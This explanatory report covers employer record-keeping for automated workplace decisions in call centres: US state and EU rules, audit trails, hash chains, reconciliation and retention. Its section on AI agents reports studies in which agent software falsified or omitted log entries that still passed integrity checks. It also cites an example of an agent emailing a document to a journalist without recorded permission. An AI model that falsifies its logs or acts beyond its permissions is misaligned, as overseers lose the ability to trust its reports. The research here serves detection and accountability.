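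The privacy rules cover "significant decisions", including those on hiring, promotion, pay, demotion, suspension, dismissal and the allocation of work. A warning isn't on the list, so it would matter only if it led to a listed decision, such as one to withhold a bonus. Predictive routing does allocate work, and no person takes part in individual assignments. The employer may therefore have to notify handlers beforehand and explain on request how the system used their data, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision. It would also have to assess the risks and keep the assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years, whichever is longer. An employer could object that routing one call is too trivial to count as a significant decision, but that argument is weaker for a policy that determines most of a handler's working day.

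Workers have a right to opt out of some automated decisions, but an exception covers allocating work if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A call centre whose system meets those conditions wouldn't have to let handlers opt out of being routed by software.

### Emotion inference without a biometric test

Newsom signed AB 1883 on the same day as SB 947. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data on their nervous system. The text sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

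The chaptered text of California's ban on inferring emotions does not limit it to biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. Software that infers a handler's mood from a written transcript may therefore be unlawful in California, though the EU's ban probably doesn't cover it. It is less clear whether California's act covers a tool that analyses only the caller. The act refers to "an individual's" emotions, which could include a caller's, but it applies to tools used "on employees". Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, but it is unclear whether they may infer emotions for that purpose.

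AB 1883 sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation. It doesn't require employers to keep records, but a record of whose speech the software analyses would be as useful here as under the EU's ban.

### The argument over burden

SB 947 was the second attempt at such a law, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reproduces, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even "the most innocuous tools". He also thought the restrictions were too broad. SB 7 would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an automated system, and he thought these ratings could be a valuable way to reward good employees. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and criticised the bill's "sweeping approach".

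SB 947 dropped the ban on customer ratings and the duty to notify workers before using a system. Business groups still opposed it, telling the committee in June that it covered low-risk tools, would raise costs and expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. They also feared that it would discourage the development of tools that can reduce bias. After the final vote, California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the complaints about low-risk uses, compliance burdens and legal risk.

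The final act addresses much of this criticism. It requires corroboration and notice only when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker, which is not a low-risk decision for the worker, and it doesn't let workers sue for damages themselves. The vagueness of "primarily" is a stronger objection, especially because the employer may have to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system. An employer that is unsure can't simply send the notice as a precaution, because the notice would be a written admission that it relied primarily on the system.

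Unions argue that employers use these systems widely and without enough supervision. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, and its allies cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all the managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. A survey by a commercial website is weak evidence for a precise figure, however. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, said that AI should not fire or discipline people without a human in control.

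In a more persuasive example from the committee's analysis, a company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, so some drivers wrongly lost a bonus. As in the handling-time case, the system recorded a real event but counted it against a worker who couldn't control it. A human check could prevent this if the reviewer looks beyond the system's own data. The unions described the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the final text requires less than that.

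### Colorado's three-year rule

Colorado law expressly requires record-keeping. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's earlier AI law, which never took effect, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Employers and other users of covered technology must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a consequential decision. These may include version identifiers, change logs and documentation of important changes made to reduce risk. Developers have a similar duty and must also tell customers about updates likely to materially affect the output.

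Colorado's act applies when an output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. This threshold is much lower than California's. Suppose a supervisor carefully reviews a score and decides to dismiss somebody partly because of it. The review would probably take the decision outside California's privacy rules, and SB 947's duty to corroborate would apply only if the score was the primary basis. Colorado's act would probably apply despite the review, even if the score was not the primary basis.

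The act covers a narrower range of decisions, however. It expressly excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management, unless they materially influence pay or access to employment. This leaves out most staffing and routing decisions and most call escalations. A dismissal or a loss of pay would most likely count as an adverse outcome. The act doesn't mention discipline, so a warning with no further effect probably falls outside it.

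Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain the worker's rights and how to request details such as the system's version and the kinds and sources of personal data used. The worker can ask for correction of inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, a meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not "default to the system output". For a performance flag, primary evidence would presumably mean the calls themselves, so rechecking only the average would not be enough.

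Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require employers to give specific reasons, and a reference to their internal standards would not be enough. If a score was among the main reasons, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. The employer would also have to describe the role of any human reviewer. "AHT above threshold" might satisfy these rules if the notice included the figures, because the draft would require the principal reasons but not a justification of the threshold.

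Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that, under the draft, an employer couldn't use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor can't supply the main reasons for an individual output. Seyfarth, another law firm, reports that a human reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, and able to do the review without the technology's help.

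The Department of Law revised the draft in October, and the rules were still not final at the hearing on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the revised draft went beyond the statute and were unworkable. He asked for at least 12 months between publication and compliance, and noted that the department hadn't published a quantitative cost estimate. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's record-keeping, disclosure and review duties. He has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and until 2030 he must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible.

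### Illinois, New York City and warehouses

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or the terms of employment, and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. Because the law covers discipline, an AI-generated flag that contributes to a warning would probably require notice. But the law doesn't require employers to give reasons for individual decisions.

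New York City's law on automated employment decision tools is better known but less relevant, because it doesn't cover rotas, routing or warnings. It requires notice and an annual bias audit for tools that substantially help employers choose people for jobs or promotions. A call centre would have to consider the law if it also used its performance scores to select supervisors.

Laws on warehouse quotas come closer to what the handler needs. California, New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed such laws for large warehouse employers. The laws generally require employers to describe each quota in writing and to let workers obtain data on their own speed. New York's law also requires employers to keep these data, along with combined figures for similar employees at the same site. After a worker leaves, the employer must keep the records from the worker's last six months for three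 years.

The 9.0-minute limit works much like a quota, since a handler who exceeds it may receive a warning. The law covers only warehouses, although a call handler's pace is just as easy to measure. If it covered call centres, the handler could ask for the limit, her own figures and those of comparable colleagues.

### Has federal law overridden the states?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state replaced that law within weeks. Someone could still challenge the new act or California's laws, but employers should plan to comply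 with them.

### The handling-time case

If the same events happened a year later, in autumn 2027, and the supervisor confirmed the flag and issued a warning, the duties would apply mainly to the warning.

| Rules | Staffing forecast | Change in routing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | none for the forecast; keep schedules for two years | no specific duty | keep the record for at least one year |
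| California: Civil Rights Council | probably none | keep data for four years if the change affects pay or another employment benefit | keep the record and the system's data for four years |
| California: SB 947 | none | none | corroboration and notice if the flag was the primary basis |
| California: privacy rules | none for a forecast of total calls | possibly notice, access and a risk assessment | probably none, unless it affects pay or leads to suspension or dismissal |
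| Colorado | excluded if routine | excluded if routine | probably none, unless it affects pay or continued employment |

Referring the handler's case to higher management would add few recordkeeping duties under most of these rules until management decided to discipline her. But her employer would have to keep the referral as a personnel record.

The routing change caused the flag, but the law is least clear about whether employers must keep records of it. An employer could keep the warning for four years but delete the old routing policy after three months, leaving a reviewer no way to find out why the handler's average had risen. When a supervisor confirms a flag, the employer should therefore keep the routing policy and the call types for as long as it keeps the warning.

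## How are records protected against alteration and omission?

A record can mislead a reviewer if somebody changed it or left something out. In the handling-time case, an employer defending a warning might raise the handler's average in the log from 9.6 minutes to 10.6, or omit the routing change that caused it. Software can make alterations easy to detect, but to find omissions, a reviewer usually needs a second record that the employer didn't write.

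### From event to entry

Each system records its own events as they happen. The phone system logs a call when it ends, the performance software logs a flag when it raises one, and the decision form logs the supervisor's answer on submission. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that calls for records to be made at the time of the event rather than reconstructed after the whole process is over.

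Each entry carries identifiers that link it to others, such as the number of the call, the flag or the policy. The entries then go into an append-only store, which lets people add and read entries but not edit or delete them. Anyone who finds a mistake adds a correction that refers to the original. For the flag that R. Hale dismissed, the trail might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Event | Linked to |
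|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 September, 15:10 | a manager approves the new routing policy | text of the policy |
| 2 | 1 October, 06:00 | the policy takes effect | entry 1 |
| 3 | 2 November, 07:00 | the software flags handler 4127 | her 800 calls in October, the 9.0-minute limit |
| 4 | 4 November, 10:40 | R. Hale dismisses the flag | entry 3, flag policy version 3 |
| 5 | 9 November, 11:30 | IT changes 40 calls from "dispute" to "other" | those calls, entry 4 |

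Hale had written that the decision depended on the call types, so entry 5 is a reason to review that decision. If the 40 calls took 12 minutes each, the handler's average for other calls was 6.7 minutes instead of 6, and with September's mix of calls she would have averaged 7.7 instead of 7.2. The dismissal still stands. But if IT had overwritten the call types, Hale's 7.2 would now look like an arithmetic mistake.

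### Audit trails for language models

Ojewale and colleagues designed a trail of this kind for language models, with three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters add entries from the software that trains, deploys and runs a model. People also add approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, within stated limits) and attestations (statements that, for example, a licence covers the training data). Each of these states who is responsible, the reasons, and the model, dataset or deployment concerned. The store layer keeps all entries in order, and the use layer lets an auditor check them, filter them by identifier, compare two versions of a system and export the relevant part of the trail.

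Linking technical events to waivers lets an auditor identify a system that works as designed but is running without permission. Suppose a waiver allows a call centre to use a call-scoring model at one site for four weeks before testing it on regional accents. If a handler disputes a score from the sixth week, an auditor can see that the waiver had expired. The design also allows for stricter profiles in which every deployment needs prior approval, so software could enforce the link.

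The design also covers vendors that won't share their records. A vendor can publish a signed reference to a record, with a hash of the contents. If a court later orders the vendor to produce the record, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not changed.

To show that the design is feasible, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library. It records training runs, requests to a running model and approvals typed in by people in one text file, and includes a program that checks the file for alterations. This shows that a few lines of code can put machine events and human decisions in the same log, but not that the log helps anyone. The bank and the hospital in the paper are invented scenarios, the library has no access controls or encryption, and the paper leaves how auditors would use such a trail to future research. Ojewale and colleagues also point out that a trail shows the order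 of events but not their causes. The entries above show that the routing changed before the flag, but the split by call type was needed to show that the change caused the flag.

### A hash chain on three records

An append-only store relies on software to refuse edits, and an administrator may be able to get around that. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and in a chain each code also depends on the one before:

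h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1))

Here h(i) is the hash stored with record i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Most systems use SHA-256, which produces hashes 64 characters long. In a simplified example, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the record, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1.

| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash if the average becomes 10.6 |
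|---|---|---|---|
| 1. average, 9.6 minutes | 96 | 7 × 1 + 96 = 103 | 7 × 1 + 106 = 113 |
| 2. limit, 9.0 minutes | 90 | 7 × 103 + 90 = 811 | 7 × 113 + 90 = 881 |
| 3. decision at 10:40 | 1040 | 7 × 811 + 1040 = 6717, so 717 | 7 × 881 + 1040 = 7207, so 207 |

If somebody changes the average to 10.6 and nothing else, a checker calculates a hash of 113 for record 1, finds 103 stored there, and knows that something is wrong. If whoever made the change also replaces 103 with 113, record 2's stored hash is wrong because it should now be 881, and correcting it makes record 3's hash wrong.

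The toy function is easy to defeat. Changing the limit to 2.0 as well would bring the second hash back to 811, and record 3 would fit again. With SHA-256, nobody is known to have found two different inputs that give the same hash. The same facts give a different hash if the fields are in a different order, so the system that Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record* puts every record into a standard form before hashing it.

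### Why somebody else should hold a recent hash

The culprit can also recalculate every hash from the altered record onwards. The chain then ends in 207 instead of 717, but every link is correct. Recalculating the hashes for a year of call-centre records would take an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. So a chain gives very little protection against the employer if only the employer holds it.

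Rebuilding the chain fails if someone else has recorded the 717. That could be an auditor, a commercial time-stamping service or a union representative who gets the latest hash by email every evening. The email would contain 64 characters and reveal nothing about the calls.

An outside copy also helps detect entries missing from the end of the chain. If somebody deletes record 3, the remaining hashes, 103 and 811, are still correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but that is true only if the auditor knows where the chain should end. Shaw produced this kind of loss by setting a database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk and then crashing it. In five runs, the database lost seven decisions it had already confirmed, and every chain still passed its check.

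Entries made since the last hash was sent to an outside holder can still be altered or deleted without detection. If a call centre takes 50,000 calls in ten hours and sends out a hash every hour, up to 5,000 call records are unprotected at any moment. That is probably acceptable for routing, since few people would know within the hour which record they will want to falsify. The system could also send a hash as soon as a flag is confirmed.

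Shaw's system also arranges hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until one is left. To prove that a particular call was among 50,000, the employer needs to supply only about 16 hashes. A handler could check that the entry she is shown for one of her calls is in that day's log without seeing anyone else's entries.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

Records have integrity if nobody has altered them, and they are complete if every event has a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that integrity can't establish completeness when the audited party writes all the records.

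The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it sends the same two and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any copy of the hash that an outsider holds are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only this log has to reach the same conclusion in both. Since every email had permission only in the first history, the auditor can't determine from the log whether all the emails sent had permission.

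The claim that an agent never sent an email without permission is much easier to disprove than to support. One email sent without permission disproves it, provided that the list of permissions is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through and that the agent can't alter. The auditor would also have to check separately that this log is accurate.

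In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied software that runs AI agents and logs what they do. They made one such program falsify its log while writing it. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the program's own hash-chain check, because nobody had altered them after they were written.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts one action at a time. When a model's reply contained several, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked actions from the model's replies, though all 19 looked complete.

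Careful reading helped only a little in detecting altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs. A panel of people noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. The AI reader that best distinguished the two noticed 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Comparing the logs with a ledger kept outside the program worked far better, finding 64 of 66 alterations in the strictest test with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These were all laboratory coding tasks, and the method requires someone to run the ledger.

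### Reconciling 50,000 calls

A call centre already has a second record of its calls, because the telephone carrier counts them for billing. If the carrier counts 50,000 calls in a day and the routing log has 49,700, at least 300 calls, or 0.6%, are missing from the log.

The totals can hide part of the problem, so the call centre should match individual calls by number and time. If 49,650 calls appear in both lists, then 350 calls are missing from the routing log, and the log has 50 entries that are not in the carrier's list. Finding both groups requires checking each list against the other.

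| Group | Calls | What the call centre finds |
|---|---|---|
| in both lists | 49,650 | nothing to explain |
| carrier only | 290 | callers hung up before reaching the routing software |
| carrier only | 40 | the routing log was down for about 30 seconds |
| carrier only | 20 | no explanation |
| routing log only | 50 | test calls inside the building |

The 290 calls don't distort a handler's average, though they matter for judging staffing. The 20 unexplained calls need a closer look, especially if they recur and cluster around one team. Missing calls can determine whether a flag is justified. If the log for another handler showed 800 calls averaging 9.6 minutes but had lost 160 calls of six minutes each, the true average would be (7,680 + 960) / 960, or 9.0 minutes, and there would be no reason for a flag.

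The carrier can't say which handler took a call or what it was about. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of important action, and a call centre would need several:

| Employer's record | Possible second record | What the second record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| routing log | carrier's list of calls | handler and type of call |
| rota | workers' own copies, payroll | why somebody changed a shift |
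| flags | count kept by the software vendor | what the supervisor considered |
| warnings | letters that workers received | informal reprimands |

A second record offers less protection if the same people control both. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites American government security controls that call for separating duties and protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion. In a call centre, the manager who sets the limit shouldn't be able to edit the call log, and the IT administrator who can edit it shouldn't also hold the outside copy of the hash.

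### Recording a decision before it takes effect

Reconciliation finds gaps afterwards. A system can also prevent some of them by acting only once the record is safely stored. Shaw tested one such program, which decides whether an AI agent may take an action and gives no decision if it can't store the record.

Shaw then caused 13 kinds of failure, such as crashing the database, cutting the network and filling the storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision the program returned was in the log exactly once. Shaw ran all of this on one laptop and didn't test power cuts or a dishonest administrator.

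The log contained decisions that never had any effect. In 287 cases the program recorded a decision but the requester got no answer, and 4,548 answers came too late to use. An entry is therefore evidence of a decision but not of an action. For example, a routing log might assign a call to a handler whose phone never rang, so a reviewer would have to check the entry against the phone system before counting the call among the handler's.

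Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could typically take 58.5 decisions a second without long delays, while 50,000 calls in ten hours come to about 1.4 a second. Deciding what to do when the log is down is harder. Callers shouldn't have to wait for a database, so routing should continue and leave a marker showing the gap, but a warning can wait until the log works again.

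### AI agents that take several steps

Each action an AI agent takes needs its own entry, with the person who authorised it and the rule that allowed it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to shorten the queue, and the agent reads the forecast, moves three handlers' breaks, raises a routing weight and messages the people affected. A single entry reading "Queue shortened at manager's request" would be true, but it wouldn't explain to a handler why her break was moved.

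A click on "OK" may not be enough to show authorisation. In a teaching example, Zhao describes a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its AI agent sends a document to a journalist. The agent's log shows only that the chat window registered a confirmation under someone's account, and the separate system that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that recipient and document. If that system's records are complete, the firm's statement is false.

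A call centre has the same problem if the agent asks "Shall I shorten the queue?" and the manager agrees. The permission should state what the agent may do, such as moving up to ten breaks today by no more than 15 minutes each. The manager doesn't have to approve each change, and Zhao warns that constant requests may encourage people to approve without thinking.

Agents can also pass tasks to other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes recording the whole chain of delegation, with a rule that each step can only reduce the authority it passes on. For example, the manager might let a planning agent move breaks and change routing weights, and the planning agent might give a scheduling agent permission only to move breaks. If the scheduling agent then changes a weight, it has exceeded its authority, even though the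 manager could have made the change. Tallam built and tested the core of the software that applies such rules, but not a complete system with working agents.

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a record that includes the versions of the rules, the options considered, and the reason for rejecting each one. Chernov tested a prototype on a public library of rules for cloud software. It could express 28 of the 49 rules, and its verdicts matched the published ones in all 42 cases it could handle. The record contained enough to answer all six audit questions, compared with two for an ordinary log of approvals and refusals, but Chernov chose the questions. A second set of rules exposed three defects, including an assumption that anything not forbidden was allowed. The tests didn't cover how the system ranks the remaining options, which someone affected by the decision would most want to know.

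### Standards and formats

The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was close to completion in autumn 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. According to Zhao, the standard reached stage 50.20, the start of ISO's final ballot, on 28 August 2026. The ballot normally lasts eight weeks, so the result was due in late October. An employer who wants to put the standard into a contract would need to check whether ISO has published it.

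Zhao lists the European standard, prEN 18229-1, as still awaiting approval at the end of September. VDE says the standard distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. That distinction would suit the handling-time case, where the performance software stayed the same but the routing around it changed.

There are several competing drafts for AI agents. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that logs of critical actions include the approver, time, details and outcome. Zhao found that the minimum fields in a September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing whose break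 the agent moved.

In *OMP Domain Profile*, Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola (2026) set out a record format for AI-assisted decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal. They work for a vendor but submitted the draft to the IETF as individuals. It expired on 7 October 2026. The format has sensible fields for the decider, the time of review, the AI output and the system's version, and it combines hashes with independent time stamps. But deciders who accept the AI's recommendation don't have to give their own reasons unless the latest bias audit found a problem with the relevant group or range of scores, so agreeing is usually easier than disagreeing.

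Adebayo and colleagues also say an auditor could verify completeness without relying on the employer's own statistics, but Zhao's proof shows that hashes and time stamps can't achieve this for decisions the employer never entered. A call centre could still use the format if it made reasons compulsory for every decision and gave the auditor a second list to check against, such as the warning letters workers received.

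## Who keeps the records, for how long, and who may see them?

In the handling-time case, suppose a routing manager approved the new policy so that disputes would go to experienced handlers. The operations manager had set the 9.0-minute limit a year earlier, and the personnel department was responsible for the flag policy, under which a confirmed flag can lead to a warning. All three did their jobs, but no one was assigned to check how the routing change would affect the flags.

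In October, 13 of the 15 handlers under the new policy went over the limit. If they work in five teams, each supervisor sees two or three flags and may well conclude that a few people have slowed down. If the call centre also refers workers to higher management after three monthly flags, most of its experienced staff could be referred by early January.

Someone could have predicted these flags with a few minutes of arithmetic before the policy took effect. The approval form for a routing change should therefore list the personnel decisions that use a number the change will affect, and the owner of those decisions should sign it too. The two managers could then set a different limit for the group or pause its flags for a month.

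An administrator who adjusts a routing weight every week can't wait for two signatures each time. The managers could approve a range of changes in advance, such as any expected to change each person's average by no more than 0.3 minutes. Emergency changes, such as rerouting calls during an outage, can take effect at once if they expire automatically, a manager reviews them the next day, and the software excludes the affected calls from everyone's average.

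### One name for each duty

| Duty | Who has it | Who shouldn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| own the routing and scheduling software, and the limit | operations manager | the vendor |
| own the flag policy | personnel manager | the supervisors who apply it |
| approve changes to limits and routing | both managers together | an administrator alone |
| write the rationale | the supervisor who decides | anyone who joins the case later |
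| sample records for quality | an internal auditor | the supervisors' own manager |
| answer requests and stop deletion in a dispute | a named records officer | the supervisor whose decision is in dispute |

In a small firm one person may have several of these duties, but nobody should check their own records.

In a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, 82% said that somebody in-house was responsible for compliance with record-keeping. Participants mostly said that management decides what to record, and the researchers warn that the records may then reflect a single perspective. An operations manager, for example, will probably think of recording queue lengths before warnings. Only 16% had identified problems in their records, such as missing details or inconsistencies between systems. That figure excludes undetected problems, which is a good reason to let the auditor choose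 the sample of records to check.

### Records the vendor holds

An employer can be responsible for records that are on somebody else's servers. *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records* (Sharma, 2026) describes how this can complicate a lawsuit. In May 2026, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* declined to make Workday hand over data on its customers' job applicants, because the plaintiffs hadn't established that Workday legally controlled those data. Workday could also withhold some bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the underlying data and used the results to give legal advice.

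The order doesn't establish that Workday failed to keep any record. But a call handler who asks for a log could easily find that the vendor says it belongs to her employer and that her employer can't extract it. California requires both vendors and employers to keep relevant records for four years, but Sharma points out that an employer may still have no contractual right to get the vendor's records promptly.

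Sharma's remedy is a contract schedule that identifies who creates, controls, keeps and produces each kind of record. Sharma wrote it for hiring software, but most of it also applies to a call centre. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Term | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| access | every record behind a flag within five working days, with the right to pass it to the worker, a regulator or a court |
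| format | a documented file that other software can read, with the identifiers that link calls, flags and settings |
| version notices | written notice before any change to a model, formula or default setting, and a dated list of past changes |
| deletion | a usable export before the vendor deletes or migrates anything, then confirmation that its own copies are gone |
| disputes | the vendor stops deleting relevant records within a day of being told |
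| testing | results of routine tests, kept separate from work for the vendor's lawyers |
| suspension | the employer may switch the scoring off without breaching a minimum-volume commitment |

If an employer has two weeks to answer a platform worker, or a month to answer an access request, five days leaves it time to read the material. The employer can test the format by choosing an old flag and trying to recalculate the average from the export, which a PDF of the dashboard would not allow.

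Contracts often promise instead that the vendor will pay the employer's legal costs, but as Sharma notes, payment can't recreate a decision. A bias audit compares outcomes across a population, so it may not explain what happened to one person either.

Small call centres may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. They can still export the log every night and decline to base warnings on any score whose records they can't obtain.

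### Amazon's 31 days

Employers must keep some records for minimum periods, and they need evidence for as long as a worker can sue. But data protection law allows them to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A French case shows how an employer can get this wrong.

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. Workers there use scanners that record each task, and software turns the scans into indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024) by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The company kept all the data and indicators for 31 days, for both permanent and temporary workers. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million.

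The CNIL considered three indicators unlawful. One registered an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded interruptions in scanning of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded those of between one and ten minutes, so workers might have to justify even a short pause. The CNIL also found that keeping every detail for a month was excessive. In its view, supervisors who wanted to help or reassign somebody could use live data and a selection of weekly figures, and weekly statistics were enough for scheduling, appraisal and training.

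Amazon disagreed with the fine (Insurance Journal, 2024), and its appeal succeeded in part. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's bulletin on national court decisions, *Flash 1 2026* (2026). The court held that the three indicators were lawful, but that Amazon had broken the law by keeping indicators for 31 days, for a variety of purposes, without distinguishing between them.

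PPC Land, a trade news site that quotes the ruling, gives more of the reasoning. The 1.25-second indicator was used to find handling errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. The ten-minute indicator ignored shorter pauses and didn't affect legally required breaks. The court seems to have understood the remaining indicator more narrowly than the CNIL's summary suggests, as covering only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. Amazon couldn't prove, as it was required to, that it needed to keep each indicator for the full 31 days.

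The court accepted fairly intrusive measurement but not storing all the results for everyone. This doesn't make 31 days a legal maximum. The purposes PPC Land lists include reassigning, supporting and evaluating workers, but not preserving evidence for a disputed warning. An employer that keeps specific records about a few people as evidence for such a dispute has a much better argument, though the ruling doesn't settle whether it may keep them.

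If every call entry had been deleted after 31 days, the September calls in the handling-time case would have been gone when R. Hale decided the flag on 4 November. The earliest were 64 days old by then. Hale could still have done the calculation from weekly totals of calls and minutes for each type of call. In October the handler took 480 disputes, which lasted 5,760 minutes, and 320 other calls, which lasted 1,920, or 12 minutes per dispute and 6 per other call. Keeping these four totals each week for two months would have meant storing about 36 numbers instead of 1,600 call entries.

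The call centre should keep records of individual calls until someone has had time to check the month's flags, because totals can look right even when they include a faulty entry, such as a line that stayed open overnight.

### A retention schedule

The employer should keep the evidence for a confirmed flag until the last day on which anyone may use the flag against the worker, and then for as long as she has to challenge a decision made on that day.

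Suppose a call centre supervisor gives a worker a warning on 4 November 2026, warnings lapse after 12 months, and workers have six months to bring a claim. The call centre could dismiss the worker on 3 November 2027, partly because of the warning, and she could sue until early May 2028. The evidence for the warning therefore has to be kept for about 18 months, three times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

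The periods below are suggestions for a European call centre. Where the law sets a longer minimum, as it does in California, the employer can move old records to an archive that supervisors can't open.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| recordings without a flag or complaint | 30 days | very intrusive and rarely needed |
| call entries | three months with the handler's name, then three more with a code | covers a monthly flag and the month before it, and the minimum for AI logs |
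| weekly totals per handler, by call type | 12 months | appraisals and comparisons |
| forecasts and rotas | two years | complaints about hours and pay |
| confirmed flag, with its calls and reasons | while it can hurt the worker, plus the time to challenge | appeal or lawsuit |
| dismissed flags from the same month | as long as the confirmed ones, with names replaced by codes | shows whether supervisors treated people alike |
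| limits, routing policies and change approvals | at least as long as any decision made under them | little personal data, and impossible to reconstruct |
| timing of supervisors' reviews, apart from confirmed flags | six months | supervisors are workers too |

A code used in place of a name still counts as personal data if someone at the call centre can match the two, so the records officer should keep the key that links them separately from the records.

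The flag has to expire with its evidence. If the call centre deletes the calls but leaves "flag confirmed" in the handler's file, she has a mark against her that nobody can check. The call centre must also remove expired flags from any count that triggers escalation and from the data used to train a model that scores her.

Deleting too much can make a system harder to check. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force's face recognition system, which deleted images of people it hadn't recognised. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. A call centre would make a similar mistake by deleting dismissed flags. Keeping too much is also a common mistake. One participant in the survey believed that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention of business activity records", although the GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data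 they no longer need.

When a dispute begins or seems likely, the records officer should order a litigation hold, which suspends deletion of the relevant records. For a disputed flag, these would be the handler's calls, the totals for the other 14 handlers under the new policy, the routing policy, the record of the limit, and any copies the vendor has. The hold should cover only the relevant records, because suspending all deletion would keep thousands of unrelated conversations. It also needs a review date, or it may outlast the dispute by years.

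### Who may see what?

| Person | May see | Normally may not see |
|---|---|---|
| the handler | the notice, the decision record, her own calls by type, totals for colleagues | colleagues' names |
| her supervisor | current figures for the team, open flags | expired flags, other teams' files |
| appeal manager | the full record and evidence, with colleagues' names if the case depends on them | unrelated files |
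| worker representatives | limits, routing policies, changes, totals by group | a worker's file without that worker's consent |
| auditor | a coded sample that the auditor has drawn | names, unless needed to check a record against outside evidence |
| regulator or court | whatever the law entitles it to, including disputed trade secrets | anything beyond that |
| vendor | data needed to run and repair the software | supervisors' reasons |

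Representatives need the settings and totals because a single flag shows little about a policy. They can also pool many workers' cases. In 2020 the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. Part of the complaint was about automated suspensions, which a single driver might have taken for an account error.

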